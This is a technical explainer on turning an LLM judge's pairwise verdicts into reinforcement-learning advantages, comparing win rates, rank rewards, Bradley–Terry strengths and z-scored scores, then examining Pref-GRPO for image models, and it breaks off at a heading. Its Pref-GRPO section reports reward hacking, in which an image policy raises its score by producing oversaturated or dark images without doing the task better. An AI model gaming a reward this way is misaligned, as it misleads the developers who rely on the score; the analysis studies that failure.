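# Win rates and ranks as training rewards: turning a judge's pairwise verdicts into advantages

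## Pairwise verdicts, rewards and advantages

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own responses. The model, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt. A scoring procedure gives the response a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the model so that responses with high rewards become more likely. For a mathematics problem, a program can score the response by comparing its final answer with the known solution. A travel plan, a short story or a research report has no known solution, so developers often use an LLM judge, a second language model instructed to assess the responses.

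Such a judge can be pointwise or pairwise, in the terms of the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025). A pointwise judge scores each response separately. A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Its answer for a pair, called a verdict, is that the first response is better, the second is better, or the two tie. A hard verdict gives only the winner, while a soft verdict gives a probability that one response is better.

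Usually, the policy samples a group of G responses to one prompt, and the judge compares them with each other. Comparing every pair, called a round robin, takes G(G − 1)/2 comparisons, or 28 for a group of eight. The verdicts describe pairs, but the training algorithm needs one number for each response. *EvoRS* (2026), a paper on reward systems for open-ended tasks, lists a winner label, a preference probability and a win-rate reward as possible outputs of a pairwise judge. Only the win rate describes a single response, so the other two still need a rule to convert them into a number for each response.

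### From rewards to advantages

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole response. For any response, calculus supplies a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that this response becomes more likely. A policy-gradient update takes that direction for each response in the group, multiplies it by a signed number called the advantage, and averages:

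$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_i the i-th response, π_θ the policy with parameters θ, and A_i the advantage. A positive advantage pushes the response's probability up and a negative one pushes it down, with a strength proportional to the size of the advantage.

The raw reward would make a poor advantage because, if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, every response with a reward above zero is pushed up, including bad ones, and the model learns only from the differences between pushes. The standard remedy is to subtract a baseline that does not depend on the response, which makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The average reward of the other responses in the group is such a baseline. For a group of G responses,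 subtracting the whole group's average instead multiplies every advantage by (G − 1)/G, a constant that the learning rate can absorb.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a mathematical reasoning model, subtracts the group's mean and then also divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

Here r_i is the reward of response i, r̄ is the mean of the group's rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Together, the subtraction and the division are called z-scoring. Every token of a response receives the same advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can gain from shifting a response's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference model, but neither mechanism depends on where the rewards come from.

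Dividing by the standard deviation removes the overall scale of the gaps between rewards, which matters a great deal when the rewards come from a judge. Suppose four responses earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, their standard deviation is about 0.22, and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the rewards are instead 0.84, 0.85, 0.86 and 0.87, the gaps are twenty times smaller but the advantages are exactly the same. This is welcome if the gaps of 0.01 reflect real differences in quality. If they come from randomness in the judge, the advantages are just as large but push the model in an arbitrary direction (the section on Pref-GRPO covers the practical effects). The advantages are all zero only when the rewards are all equal. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes nothing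 to the update even if most of its responses were wrong.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) raised a different objection to the division, that it gives some prompts more weight than others for no good reason. The Dr. GRPO variant ("GRPO Done Right") drops the division, so the advantage is just the reward minus the mean. In the example above, the second group's advantages would then be a twentieth of the first's.

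The textbook account in *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the objection with right-or-wrong rewards. If seven of eight responses are right, the wrong one gets an advantage of −2.65, whereas an even split gives each response 1 or −1. Lopsided groups still do not dominate training. Bay and Yearick prove that with such rewards, the pushes in a group add up to the standard deviation of its rewards times the contrast between its average right and average wrong response. For an equally strong contrast, an even split therefore moves the model most. In a group of eight, it counts about 1.5 times as much as a seven-to-one split under GRPO, and about 2.3 times as much without dividing by the standard deviation.

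### Why compare at all

Pointwise judges tend to produce the tight groups that z-scoring handles badly. *AffectOmni* (2026), which trains a model to reason about emotions in images of people and art, abandons independent scores because they cluster, giving responses of different quality nearly the same number, and because the judge's standard drifts. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) expect the clustering to get worse as training succeeds, since a better policy writes responses that resemble each other more. The scores then fall in a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 0.9 out of 1, where the judge's noise is as large as the differences between scores. *QUEST* (2026), which presents a research agent, reports inflated scores with a simple three-step scale and suggests that the judge may have scored generously because it had nothing to compare with.

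A pairwise comparison doesn't need a scoring scale. The judge only has to decide whether one travel plan is better than another, rather than whether it deserves 0.81 or 0.86. This loses the absolute level of the scores, but GRPO doesn't use that anyway because it subtracts the group mean. A hard verdict also loses the size of the gaps within the group.

Pairwise comparison has its own drawbacks. The number of pairs grows with the square of the group size. Judges also show position bias, a tendency to favour the response presented first or the one presented second. And a judge that rarely declares ties can pick winners from a group of eight equally poor responses, which a consistent pointwise judge would score alike.

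### Win rate, rank reward and Bradley–Terry strength

The simplest way to get from verdicts to rewards is to count. The win rate of a response is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, define it for a round robin as

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}(y_i\succ y_j)$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the judge prefers response i to response j and 0 otherwise. A response that beats three of its seven opponents has a win rate of 3/7, or about 0.43. As written, the formula gives nothing to either side for a tie; other methods count a tie as half a win, a choice with consequences of its own. With soft verdicts, one can put the judge's probability in place of the indicator.

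A rank reward depends only on a response's place in the group's ordering. In the version that Zhang and colleagues use, the best response has rank 0 and the worst rank G − 1, and

$$r_i=1-\frac{\operatorname{rank}(i)}{G-1}$$

The best response thus gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. In a group of eight, second place gets 6/7. The formula doesn't specify how to order the responses. One can sort them by win rate, run a knockout tournament, or sort them by a pointwise model's scores and then discard the scores. *GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses the last method, but also skips z-scoring and spaces the advantages themselves evenly from 2 down to −2.

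The third approach fits a statistical model to the verdicts. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, gives each response a strength s and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(y_i\succ y_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function. Equal strengths give a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. Training provides the verdicts but not the strengths, so a fitting procedure searches for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so only the differences between strengths are meaningful. The fitted strengths can then serve as rewards.

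Unlike a plain win count, a fitted strength takes account of the opposition, so beating a strong response counts for more than beating a weak one. This matters when the responses have not all met the same opponents. The model also assumes, as counting does not, that all the responses lie on one line, so no set of strengths can make A the favourite over B, B over C and C over A. If the judge's verdicts form such a cycle, at least one of them must be a win for a response that the model does not favour.

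### Order and distance

Three runners finish a race in 10:00, 10:01 and 12:00 minutes. The finishing order shows who beat whom, but only the times show that the second runner lost by one second and the third finished 119 seconds after the second. The second gap would still be 119 times the first if the stopwatch had started five seconds late or counted in minutes instead of seconds.

Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, introduced the names still used for these two kinds of information. A finishing order is ordinal. Numbers whose differences can be compared, such as temperatures in Celsius, form an interval scale. Narens (1981) states the distinction exactly: one may replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others that keep the order, but on an interval scale one may only multiply every number by the same positive constant and add another constant.

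Z-scoring treats rewards as interval data, so the gaps between rewards matter as well as their order. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, notes that GRPO's advantages stay the same only under the changes an interval scale allows, which are adding a constant to every reward or multiplying every reward by a positive constant. Squaring the earlier rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 keeps their order but raises the best response's advantage from 1.34 to 1.50 and lowers the runner-up's from 0.45 to 0.26. A judge that orders responses perfectly but stretches the top of its scale would therefore train a somewhat different model, unless the rewards were based on ranks, which the stretching would not change.

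Rank rewards still make assumptions about distance. In the race they would be 1, 0.5 and 0, as if the runners had finished at even intervals. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes Stevens as calling it "of questionable propriety" to compute means and standard deviations from rank order alone, and z-scoring rank rewards does just that. To defend the practice, one has to treat the rewards only as settings for how strongly training raises or lowers each response's probability, not as measurements of its quality. Even spacing is then a design decision, to be judged by how well training goes.

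### Direction, frequency and size

The choice between these rewards depends on what one assumes about the judge. The weakest assumption is that when the judge prefers A to B, A is the better response. A stronger one is that the judge's probabilities match observed frequencies. If it gives A a 70 per cent chance, then in a hundred such cases people, or whatever standard one trusts, should prefer the favoured response about seventy times. The strongest assumption is that the judge is right about how much better A is.

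How often one response beats another is easy to confuse with how much better it is. If two travel plans are identical except that one gets a museum's closing time wrong by ten minutes, nearly every reader would prefer the correct plan, so its probability of winning is close to 1 although the difference in quality is small. Readers might split 60 to 40 between two essays in very different styles, even though each reader feels strongly. The Bradley–Terry model equates the probability of winning with the size of the difference by construction, because it defines the difference in strength between two responses as the logarithm of the odds that one beats the other. It would put the travel plans far apart and the essays close together.

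Rank rewards and win rates from hard verdicts depend only on which response the judge prefers in each pair. Averaging soft verdicts also uses the judge's probabilities, so a judge that assigns 95 per cent where 60 would be right distorts the rewards even if it always picks the right winner. Bradley–Terry strengths depend on win frequencies and on the logistic formula that converts them into distances. Z-scored pointwise scores require the relative sizes of the gaps between scores to be right.

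DeepSeekMath defended GRPO partly by arguing that its group-relative advantage suits reward models, the scoring networks that developers typically train on comparisons between responses. Choi and colleagues think it suits them only partly. Training on comparisons teaches a reward model which of two responses is better, so the sign of a score difference may be reliable, but its magnitude is often biased and still affects the policy's training after z-scoring.

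Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, makes a similar case for LLM judges, arguing that they are better at comparing responses than at measuring quality. He grants that comparisons lose information, since a bare verdict cannot distinguish a narrow win from a large one. If the judge could measure quality well, there would be no gain to offset that loss. But he argues that the sizes of the differences are often false precision, while a win probability keeps its meaning even when the judge's scale shifts or compresses. A later section examines the evidence on how far that holds for actual judges. Sood also accepts that knowing which response wins is not enough when a decision depends on an absolute standard, such as a safety threshold.

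## One group of responses scored by win rate, by rank and by score

Suppose a policy writes four plans for a day in Lisbon, and a judge compares all six pairs. The judge prefers plan A to the other three, B to C and D, and C to D, so there are no ties and the verdicts fit the single ordering A, B, C, D. The plans win 3, 2, 1 and 0 of their three comparisons, which gives win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. If the best plan has rank 0, the rank rewards are the same four numbers.

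### Why win rate and rank agree

The match holds for any group size, provided that the judge has compared every pair, declared no ties and produced no cycles. Under these conditions the verdicts always define an ordering. One response must have beaten all the others. If every response had lost to another, moving repeatedly from a response to one that beat it would eventually lead back to a response already visited, because the group is finite. The verdicts would then form a loop, and in a full round robin any loop longer than three contains a cycle of three, which the conditions rule out. The unbeaten response takes first place. Repeating the argument on the remaining responses fills second place, then third, until every response has a rank.

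A response at rank k has lost to the k responses above it and beaten the remaining G − 1 − k. Its win rate is therefore

$$w=\frac{G-1-k}{G-1}=1-\frac{k}{G-1}$$

The right-hand side is the rank reward that Zhang and colleagues use. If ranks start at 1 instead of 0, this reward is written (G − rank)/(G − 1). Equal rewards give equal advantages after z-scoring.

Two other methods use the same numbers on a different scale. In GOPO, Choi and colleagues assign evenly spaced advantages from 2 down to −2, which equal 4w − 2. For four responses, these are 1.49 times the z-scored values, a constant factor that amounts to a larger learning rate. Yu counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1 and averages the results, which gives 2w − 1. He points out that evolution strategies, an older family of optimisation methods that try random changes to a model's parameters, used rewards of this form, called centred ranks.

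The table shows the advantages for the four plans. Its last two rows use scores of 0.83, 0.82, 0.81 and 0.40 from a pointwise judge.

| Rule | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, z-scored | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Rank reward, z-scored | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| GOPO | 2.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| Scores, z-scored | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.52 | −1.73 |
| Scores minus their mean (Dr. GRPO) | 0.115 | 0.105 | 0.095 | −0.315 |

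### A fixed spread and a fixed mean

Since the win rates are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, their standard deviation depends only on the group size:

$$\operatorname{std}(w)=\sqrt{\frac{G+1}{12\,(G-1)}}$$

When the judge ranks the responses consistently, the standard deviation of their win rates is 0.373 for four responses and 0.327 for eight, and it approaches 0.289 in very large groups. It cannot shrink towards zero as the standard deviation of clustered scores does. Wang and colleagues count the larger variance among the benefits of win rates, but it follows from how win rates are calculated and is no evidence that the judge has found real differences. A judge that puts four equally good plans in a consistent order also produces 0.373. Z-scoring also removes the overall scale, so using win rates changes only the relative sizes of the responses' advantages.

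Dr. GRPO drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation because that step gives some prompts more weight than others. This doesn't happen with this kind of reward, because the standard deviation is 0.373 in every group and dividing by it has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

Each comparison produces one win, so the mean win rate in a group is also fixed, at one half, and one response's win rate can rise only if another's falls. The average training reward therefore stays at 0.5 however much the policy improves, which makes it useless for monitoring progress. Because the mean is constant, subtracting it does not introduce the factor of (G − 1)/G that, as mentioned earlier, arises with an ordinary reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this changes the balance in a reward that adds a win rate to an ordinary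 score. In GRPO without division by the standard deviation, subtracting the group mean gives the win-rate part G/(G − 1) times its intended weight relative to the score, or a third more in a group of four.

### From a ranking back to win rates

ArenaRL derives a ranking from matches. The identity also allows win rates to be computed from a ranking, as *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) does for a model that answers questions about images. A program checks the answers, and a judge then reads all the correct responses to a question together and sorts them into tiers by their reasoning. Each response earns one point for every response in a lower tier and half a point for every other response in its own tier, and the total is divided by the number of other correct responses. The result is the win rate the response would have if the judge compared every pair of correct responses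 and its verdicts always agreed with the tiers. Sorting takes one judge call, while a round robin of eight correct responses would take 28.

Jia and colleagues subtract the mean from these win rates and add the result to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. If A, B and C are correct, in that order of quality, and D is wrong, the totals are 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. These are evenly spaced, so z-scoring gives 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34 again. As Jia and colleagues intend, training makes C less likely even though its answer is correct, because its reasoning is the weakest of the three.

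On average over five benchmarks, the trained model gave a correct answer without reasoning that contradicted it 54.7 per cent of the time with the ranking reward, 52.3 per cent when the same judge scored each response separately, and 47.4 per cent with correctness as the only reward. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of converting verdicts into win rates, because with the ranking reward the judge also saw the responses side by side.

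### When scores and ranks disagree about C

The pointwise scores in the first table put the plans in the same order as the verdicts, yet C gets an advantage of 0.52 from its score and −0.45 from its rank. D's low score pulls the mean down to 0.715, so the other three plans lie above it. With ranks, half of the responses always fall below the mean, however good they are. The advantages of A and C are 0.11 apart by score, while those of C and D are 2.25 apart. By rank, A and C are 1.79 apart, twice as far as C and D.

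Which of the two is wrong depends on the plans. If A, B and C are all sensible and differ only in where they stop for lunch, while D relies on a train that doesn't run, then the scores are right, and the rank reward discourages a good plan over a trivial difference. If the judge orders the three good plans at random, the harm is mainly extra noise, because over many groups each plan would come first, second and third equally often, for an average advantage of 0.45. But if the judge always puts the shortest of the three last, training steadily discourages short plans.

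If A, B and C differ a great deal but the judge gives them similar scores, the scores are wrong. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) attributes this risk to scoring each response without seeing the others. Z-scoring then teaches the policy to avoid plans like D, but almost nothing about the difference between A and C. Choi and colleagues designed GOPO for this situation, to amplify differences that are small but reliable. Spacing the responses evenly amplifies unreliable differences just as much, so the argument for GOPO depends on the differences being reliable.

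The opposite error occurs when a group has only one good response. With scores of 0.83, 0.42, 0.41 and 0.40, B (0.42) gets an advantage of −0.52 from its score but 0.45 from its rank. Training on ranks would make a poor plan more likely because two others were slightly worse.

The choice of rule also determines how much harm a wrong ordering does. *GRRM* (2026), a paper on reward models for machine translation, argues that any inversion in a group's ordering misleads GRPO's update. With score rewards, if the judge had swapped the scores of A and C, A would get 0.52 and C 0.63. GRPO would still make both plans more likely, by nearly the right amounts. With rank rewards, the same swap would give C 1.34 and A −0.45.

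### Where win rate and rank part

The identity holds only when the verdicts are hard, complete, and free of ties and cycles. Even one tie makes it fail, by an amount that depends on the counting rule, which has its own section. The next table shows the win rates and z-scored advantages that result from changing the verdicts on the four plans in other ways, one at a time.

| Verdicts | Win rates of A, B, C, D | Advantages of A, B, C, D |
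|---|---|---|
| Complete and consistent | 1, 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 |
| C beats A, otherwise unchanged | 0.67, 0.67, 0.67, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |
| Soft, well calibrated | 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.05 | 0.76, 0.57, 0.38, −1.72 |
| Soft, overconfident | 0.95, 0.66, 0.38, 0.01 | 1.29, 0.47, −0.35, −1.41 |
| Only A–B and C–D compared | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| Only A–B, B–C, C–D and A–D compared | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.41, 0, 0, −1.41 |

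#### Cycles

If one verdict changes so that C beats A, the verdicts form a cycle: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. All three still beat D, so each has two wins and the same win rate. They would get this same win rate if the judge had declared a three-way tie and each tie counted as half a win.

A rank reward has to put the three in order. Any order contradicts at least one verdict, and three orders contradict only one: ABC, BCA and CAB. Nothing in the verdicts favors one of these over the others, yet A's advantage is 1.34 in the first, −0.45 in the second and 0.45 in the third. In a knockout tournament, the draw decides the winner, because whichever of the three meets D first wins. For example, if A meets D while B meets C, B beats C and then loses the final to A. The seeded bracket in ArenaRL pairs the top seed with the bottom one, so if D is seeded last, the top seed always wins.

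In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem about ranking people. They tested language models as judges of who should get emergency housing or be treated first in a hospital, and they object that when verdicts form cycles, a person's rank depends on how the contradictions happen to be resolved.

The number of cycles c follows from the number of wins of each response, s_i, without any need to inspect the individual verdicts. *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018), a paper on evaluating classifiers, gives the formula as

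$$c=\frac{G(G-1)(2G-1)}{12}-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{G}s_i^2$$

For four responses, the first term is 7. Win counts of 3, 2, 1 and 0 have squares that add up to 14, so there are no cycles. Win counts of 2, 2, 2 and 0 have squares that add up to 12, so there is one. Each additional cycle lowers the sum of squares by 2, which means the win rates are less spread out when there are more cycles. In a group of eight, the standard deviation of the win rates falls from 0.327 with no cycles to 0.071 with 20, the maximum. In a group with an odd number of responses, it can reach zero.

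When the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, the spread of the win rates is no longer fixed, so GRPO and Dr. GRPO are no longer equivalent. If a judge decides every comparison in a group of eight by tossing a coin, the variance of the win rates is, on average, a third of its value under consistent verdicts. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so its advantages shrink to about 58 per cent of their usual size. GRPO's z-scoring scales them back up to full size, and a forced ranking has the full spread from the start, so in both cases coin tosses move the policy as strongly as careful verdicts would.

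Cycles can reveal an unreliable judge, but a judge can also be wrong without producing any. If it had wrongly preferred B to A, the verdicts would fit the ordering B, A, C, D perfectly. Pokharel and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and then reports comparisons that agree with the shuffled order. Its comparisons never contradict each other within a run, but its rankings contain no information about the candidates' quality.

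#### Soft verdicts

Now suppose the judge gives probabilities of 0.55 for A over B, 0.60 for A over C, 0.55 for B over C, and 0.95 for each of the three over D. A's average probability of winning is (0.55 + 0.60 + 0.95)/3, or 0.70. The averages for B, C and D are 0.65, 0.60 and 0.05. The order of the plans is unchanged, but C's advantage is now 0.38 instead of −0.45, close to the advantage computed from its score, because the soft verdicts preserve the fact that the first three plans are hard to tell apart.

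If the judge always names the favourite, hard verdicts give the plain ranking. If it picks each winner at random with the stated probabilities, the win rates before z-scoring average 0.70, 0.65, 0.60 and 0.05 over repeated judging, though they can be quite different in any single round.

Soft verdicts lose their benefit when the judge is overconfident. If it gives 0.90 instead of 0.55, 0.95 instead of 0.60 and 0.99 instead of 0.95, the advantages are 1.29, 0.47, −0.35 and −1.41, nearly the same as from ranks. Less exaggeration is enough to make C's advantage negative. If C's chance of beating D stays at 0.95, C's average win probability falls below one half once the probabilities of A and B beating it add up to more than 1.45. This happens if the judge gives 0.76 and 0.70 instead of the correct 0.60 and 0.55.

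Underconfidence is harmless if the judge shrinks every margin over one half by the same factor. If it halves them, for example, 0.60 becomes 0.55 and 0.95 becomes 0.725. Every win rate then moves halfway towards 0.5, and z-scoring removes the change. Only the relative sizes of the margins within a group need to be right.

#### Missing matches

To save calls, a method might compare each plan with only one other. If A is compared with B and C with D, then B, the second-best plan, loses to the best and has a win rate of 0, while C, the third-best, beats the worst and has a win rate of 1. Their advantages are −1 and 1, the reverse of their true order, even though both verdicts were correct.

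Using four comparisons instead of two fixes part of this problem. Each plan now meets two others. A wins both of its matches and D loses both, but B and C win one each, so both get an advantage of zero. In one of their tournament formats, Zhang and colleagues break such ties with the Buchholz score, borrowed from chess, which adds up the wins of a player's opponents. B's opponents, A and C, have three wins between them, while C's opponents, B and D, have one, so B ranks higher. The Buchholz score wouldn't help in the two-match schedule, because it only separates responses with equal numbers of wins.

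An incomplete schedule can also hide cycles, because a cycle among three responses shows up only when all three pairs have been compared. Pokharel and colleagues note that a method that compares each pair with probability p compares all three pairs in a given trio with probability p³, which is one trio in eight when half of the comparisons are made. The four-match schedule contains no complete trio, so A, B and C could form a cycle and the verdicts would not show it.

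### What each rule needs from the judge

The next table lists, for each rule, what the judge has to get right and which distortions change the advantages and which don't. The entries for win rates assume a full round robin.

| Rule | What the judge must get right | Harmless distortion | Harmful distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank reward | Direction of each verdict, with all verdicts fitting one ordering | Any stretching of scores or probabilities that keeps every winner | A wrong winner, or a cycle that forces an arbitrary order |
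| Win rate from hard verdicts | Direction of each verdict | The same | A wrong winner |
| Win rate from soft verdicts, z-scored | Calibrated probabilities, up to a common factor on the margins | Equal underconfidence on every pair | Overconfidence on close pairs |
| Bradley–Terry strength | Calibrated win frequencies that follow the logistic formula | None in the frequencies, though opponents may differ in strength | Frequencies that exaggerate or understate the odds |
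| Scores, z-scored | Calibrated gaps within each group | A shifted zero or a different unit | Compression at one end of the scale, or one stray score |
| Scores minus their mean | Calibrated gaps, in the same unit for every prompt | A shifted zero | A scale that is wider on some prompts than on others |

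## Pref-GRPO: win rates as rewards for image generation

Pref-GRPO uses the plain win rate as the reward for training text-to-image models. Wang and colleagues developed it after training with pointwise scores led to reward hacking, where the policy earns more reward without doing the task better. They trained FLUX.1-dev, an open-source image model, with GRPO and took the rewards from HPSv2, a model that predicts how much people will like an image. The score kept rising, but from about step 160 the images became oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, another scoring model, the score also rose while the images grew unnaturally dark.

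### How small gaps become full-sized advantages

This kind of image model starts from random noise and refines it over many steps. GRPO needs random choices whose probability it can change, so the training method adds fresh randomness at each step. All the steps for an image receive the same advantage. The images for one prompt share their starting noise, which probably makes them more alike, and a pointwise model gives them nearly the same score.

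Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four images of a porcelain fox racing a terracotta rabbit along the Great Wall. The table shows the rewards and advantages from HPSv2 and from a pairwise judge.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 score | 0.3457 | 0.3530 | 0.3496 | 0.3494 |
| Advantage from the score | −1.44 | 1.39 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| Win rate from the pairwise judge | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
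| Advantage from the win rate | −1.34 | 0.45 | 1.34 | −0.45 |

The scores differ by at most 0.0073, but their standard deviation is only 0.0026, so z-scoring turns that difference into an advantage gap of 2.83. Wang and colleagues call this an illusory advantage and consider it the underlying cause of the reward hacking.

Their argument starts from the advantage written as a gap divided by a spread, A_i = Δr_i/σ, where Δr_i is the reward minus the group mean and σ is the group's standard deviation. Since σ is the same for the whole group, it can move to the front of the gradient:

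$$\nabla_\theta J=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Delta r_i\,\nabla_\theta\rho_i\right]$$

Here ρ_i is the probability of image i under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it, averaged over the refinement steps. Wang and colleagues conclude that the gradient's size is proportional to 1/σ, so a group with nearly identical scores produces a very large update.

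That conclusion doesn't follow, because the gaps inside the brackets shrink along with σ. The squares of z-scored advantages always add up to G, whatever the rewards were, and Bay and Yearick showed that for right-or-wrong rewards, a smaller σ even means a smaller update. The factor 1/σ is the ratio of GRPO's update to the one Dr. GRPO would make from the same scores. A group with close scores therefore gets about as much influence as one with large differences, which may be far too much, but its update doesn't grow without limit.

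*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) explains the harm more accurately by treating each reward as the response's true value plus noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.002, it makes up about 1 per cent of the variance in scores for a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.02, but 80 per cent for a group whose true values have a standard deviation of 0.001. After z-scoring, the second group changes the policy as much as the first, but in a mostly random direction.

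For the images to get steadily darker, the scoring model must have a consistent preference, because the effects of random noise alone would largely cancel over many prompts. Wang and colleagues observe that HPSv2 favours saturated colours. When the images are otherwise alike, even a slight preference of this kind can decide which one scores highest, and z-scoring then gives that image as large an advantage as a clear difference in quality would.

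The Pref-GRPO paper also suggests that HPSv2 leads to hacking faster than UnifiedReward because its scores have a smaller standard deviation. But in the example, HPSv2's scores are near 0.35 and UnifiedReward's are above 3, so part of the difference in standard deviation comes from the scores' units, which z-scoring removes. Hacking depends on how large the bias and noise in the scores are compared with the real differences in quality.

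### Dropping the division instead

If dividing by σ causes the problem, the simplest remedy is to leave the division out, as Dr. GRPO does. *GARDO* (2025), another paper on reward hacking in image generation, reports that this helps. It also criticises Pref-GRPO for needing a lot of compute and for working only with preference-based reward models. The paper on diversity and quality reports the same benefit for text, where dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses with a Bradley–Terry reward model.

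*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) also suggests filtering out prompts whose images receive similar scores, or using a reward model that distinguishes better between those images.

Wang and colleagues object that scaling advantages down amounts to lowering the learning rate, and that scaling σ up makes it harder for the policy to learn from meaningful differences. The first point holds if every group's advantages shrink by the same factor, but dropping the division by σ weakens groups with close scores relative to those with large gaps. Their stronger objection is that a smaller update still moves the policy towards whatever the scoring model rates highly. If UnifiedReward gives dark images higher scores, dropping the division slows the drift towards darkness but doesn't reverse it.

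### From eight images to eight advantages

Pref-GRPO samples eight images for each prompt. UnifiedReward-Think, a judge model that writes out its reasoning before choosing, then compares all 28 pairs. Pref-GRPO computes each image's win rate, giving neither image credit for a tie. It then z-scores the win rates to get the advantages for the usual GRPO update. *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (2026) later adopted the same reward.

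If the judge's verdicts are consistent and contain no ties, the win rates match rank rewards, and the eight advantages are always ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. This limits how much one image can gain by standing out. With z-scored pointwise scores, an image that scores far above seven equally scored ones gets 2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. The 1.53 limit depends on the verdicts being consistent. An image that loses every comparison gets −2.65 if the other seven beat each other in cycles and end up with equal win rates.

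In the fox example, the limit has little effect, since win rates reduce the gap between the highest and lowest advantages only from 2.83 to 2.68. The change in the top image matters more. Image 3 has the highest win rate, while image 2 has the highest HPSv2 score, so the two methods train the policy towards different images.

### Results on FLUX.1-dev

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 generated prompts with 64 H20 GPUs. They compared Pref-GRPO with GRPO on scores from HPSv2, from UnifiedReward, and from HPSv2 combined with CLIP, an older model that measures how well an image matches text.

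The main test in Pref-GRPO is UniGenBench, a benchmark introduced in the same paper. It has 600 prompts, each with one to five requirements, such as a facial expression or a word that should appear in the image. The trained model draws four images per prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges whether each image meets each requirement. Its decisions matched the majority of five human annotators in 83 per cent of 400 sampled cases. GenEval and T2I-CompBench are existing benchmarks that check objects, colours and spatial relations.

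| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 48.17 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 46.77 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 61.81 | 64.85 | 49.18 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 50.20 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.46 | 70.53 | 51.85 |

Pref-GRPO comes first on all three, but its lead varies by task. On UniGenBench, it beats training on UnifiedReward scores by 12.69 points at rendering text and 12.04 at logical reasoning, but by less than one point at grammar and world knowledge. The largest gains are on tasks where a judge has to check details against the prompt. A judge that reasons in writing may do this better than one that only gives a score.

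Automatic measures of image quality also favour Pref-GRPO:

| Training reward | UnifiedReward | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 3.04 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 3.09 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| HPSv2 and CLIP scores | 3.08 | 22.61 | 1.30 | 6.25 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 3.14 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 3.26 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

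These measures are poor evidence that Pref-GRPO avoids reward hacking, because they also rise for the models that Wang and colleagues describe as hacked. The model trained on HPSv2 scores beats the base model on all four, even though its images are oversaturated and its results on all three benchmarks are worse. The model trained on UnifiedReward scores also improves on the benchmarks, so the evidence that it was hacked is the images themselves, which turned dark in the published examples. The human annotators checked whether images met the requirements and did not rate their appearance.

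The model trained to maximise UnifiedReward's score gets a lower UnifiedReward score in this test than Pref-GRPO's model, 3.14 against 3.26. This is also odd, because if training had simply over-optimised for the score, we would expect the model to lead on at least that measure. The evaluated version may come from early in training, the gains may not carry over to new prompts, or noisy advantages may have made training on the scores inefficient.

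### The same scores turned into win rates

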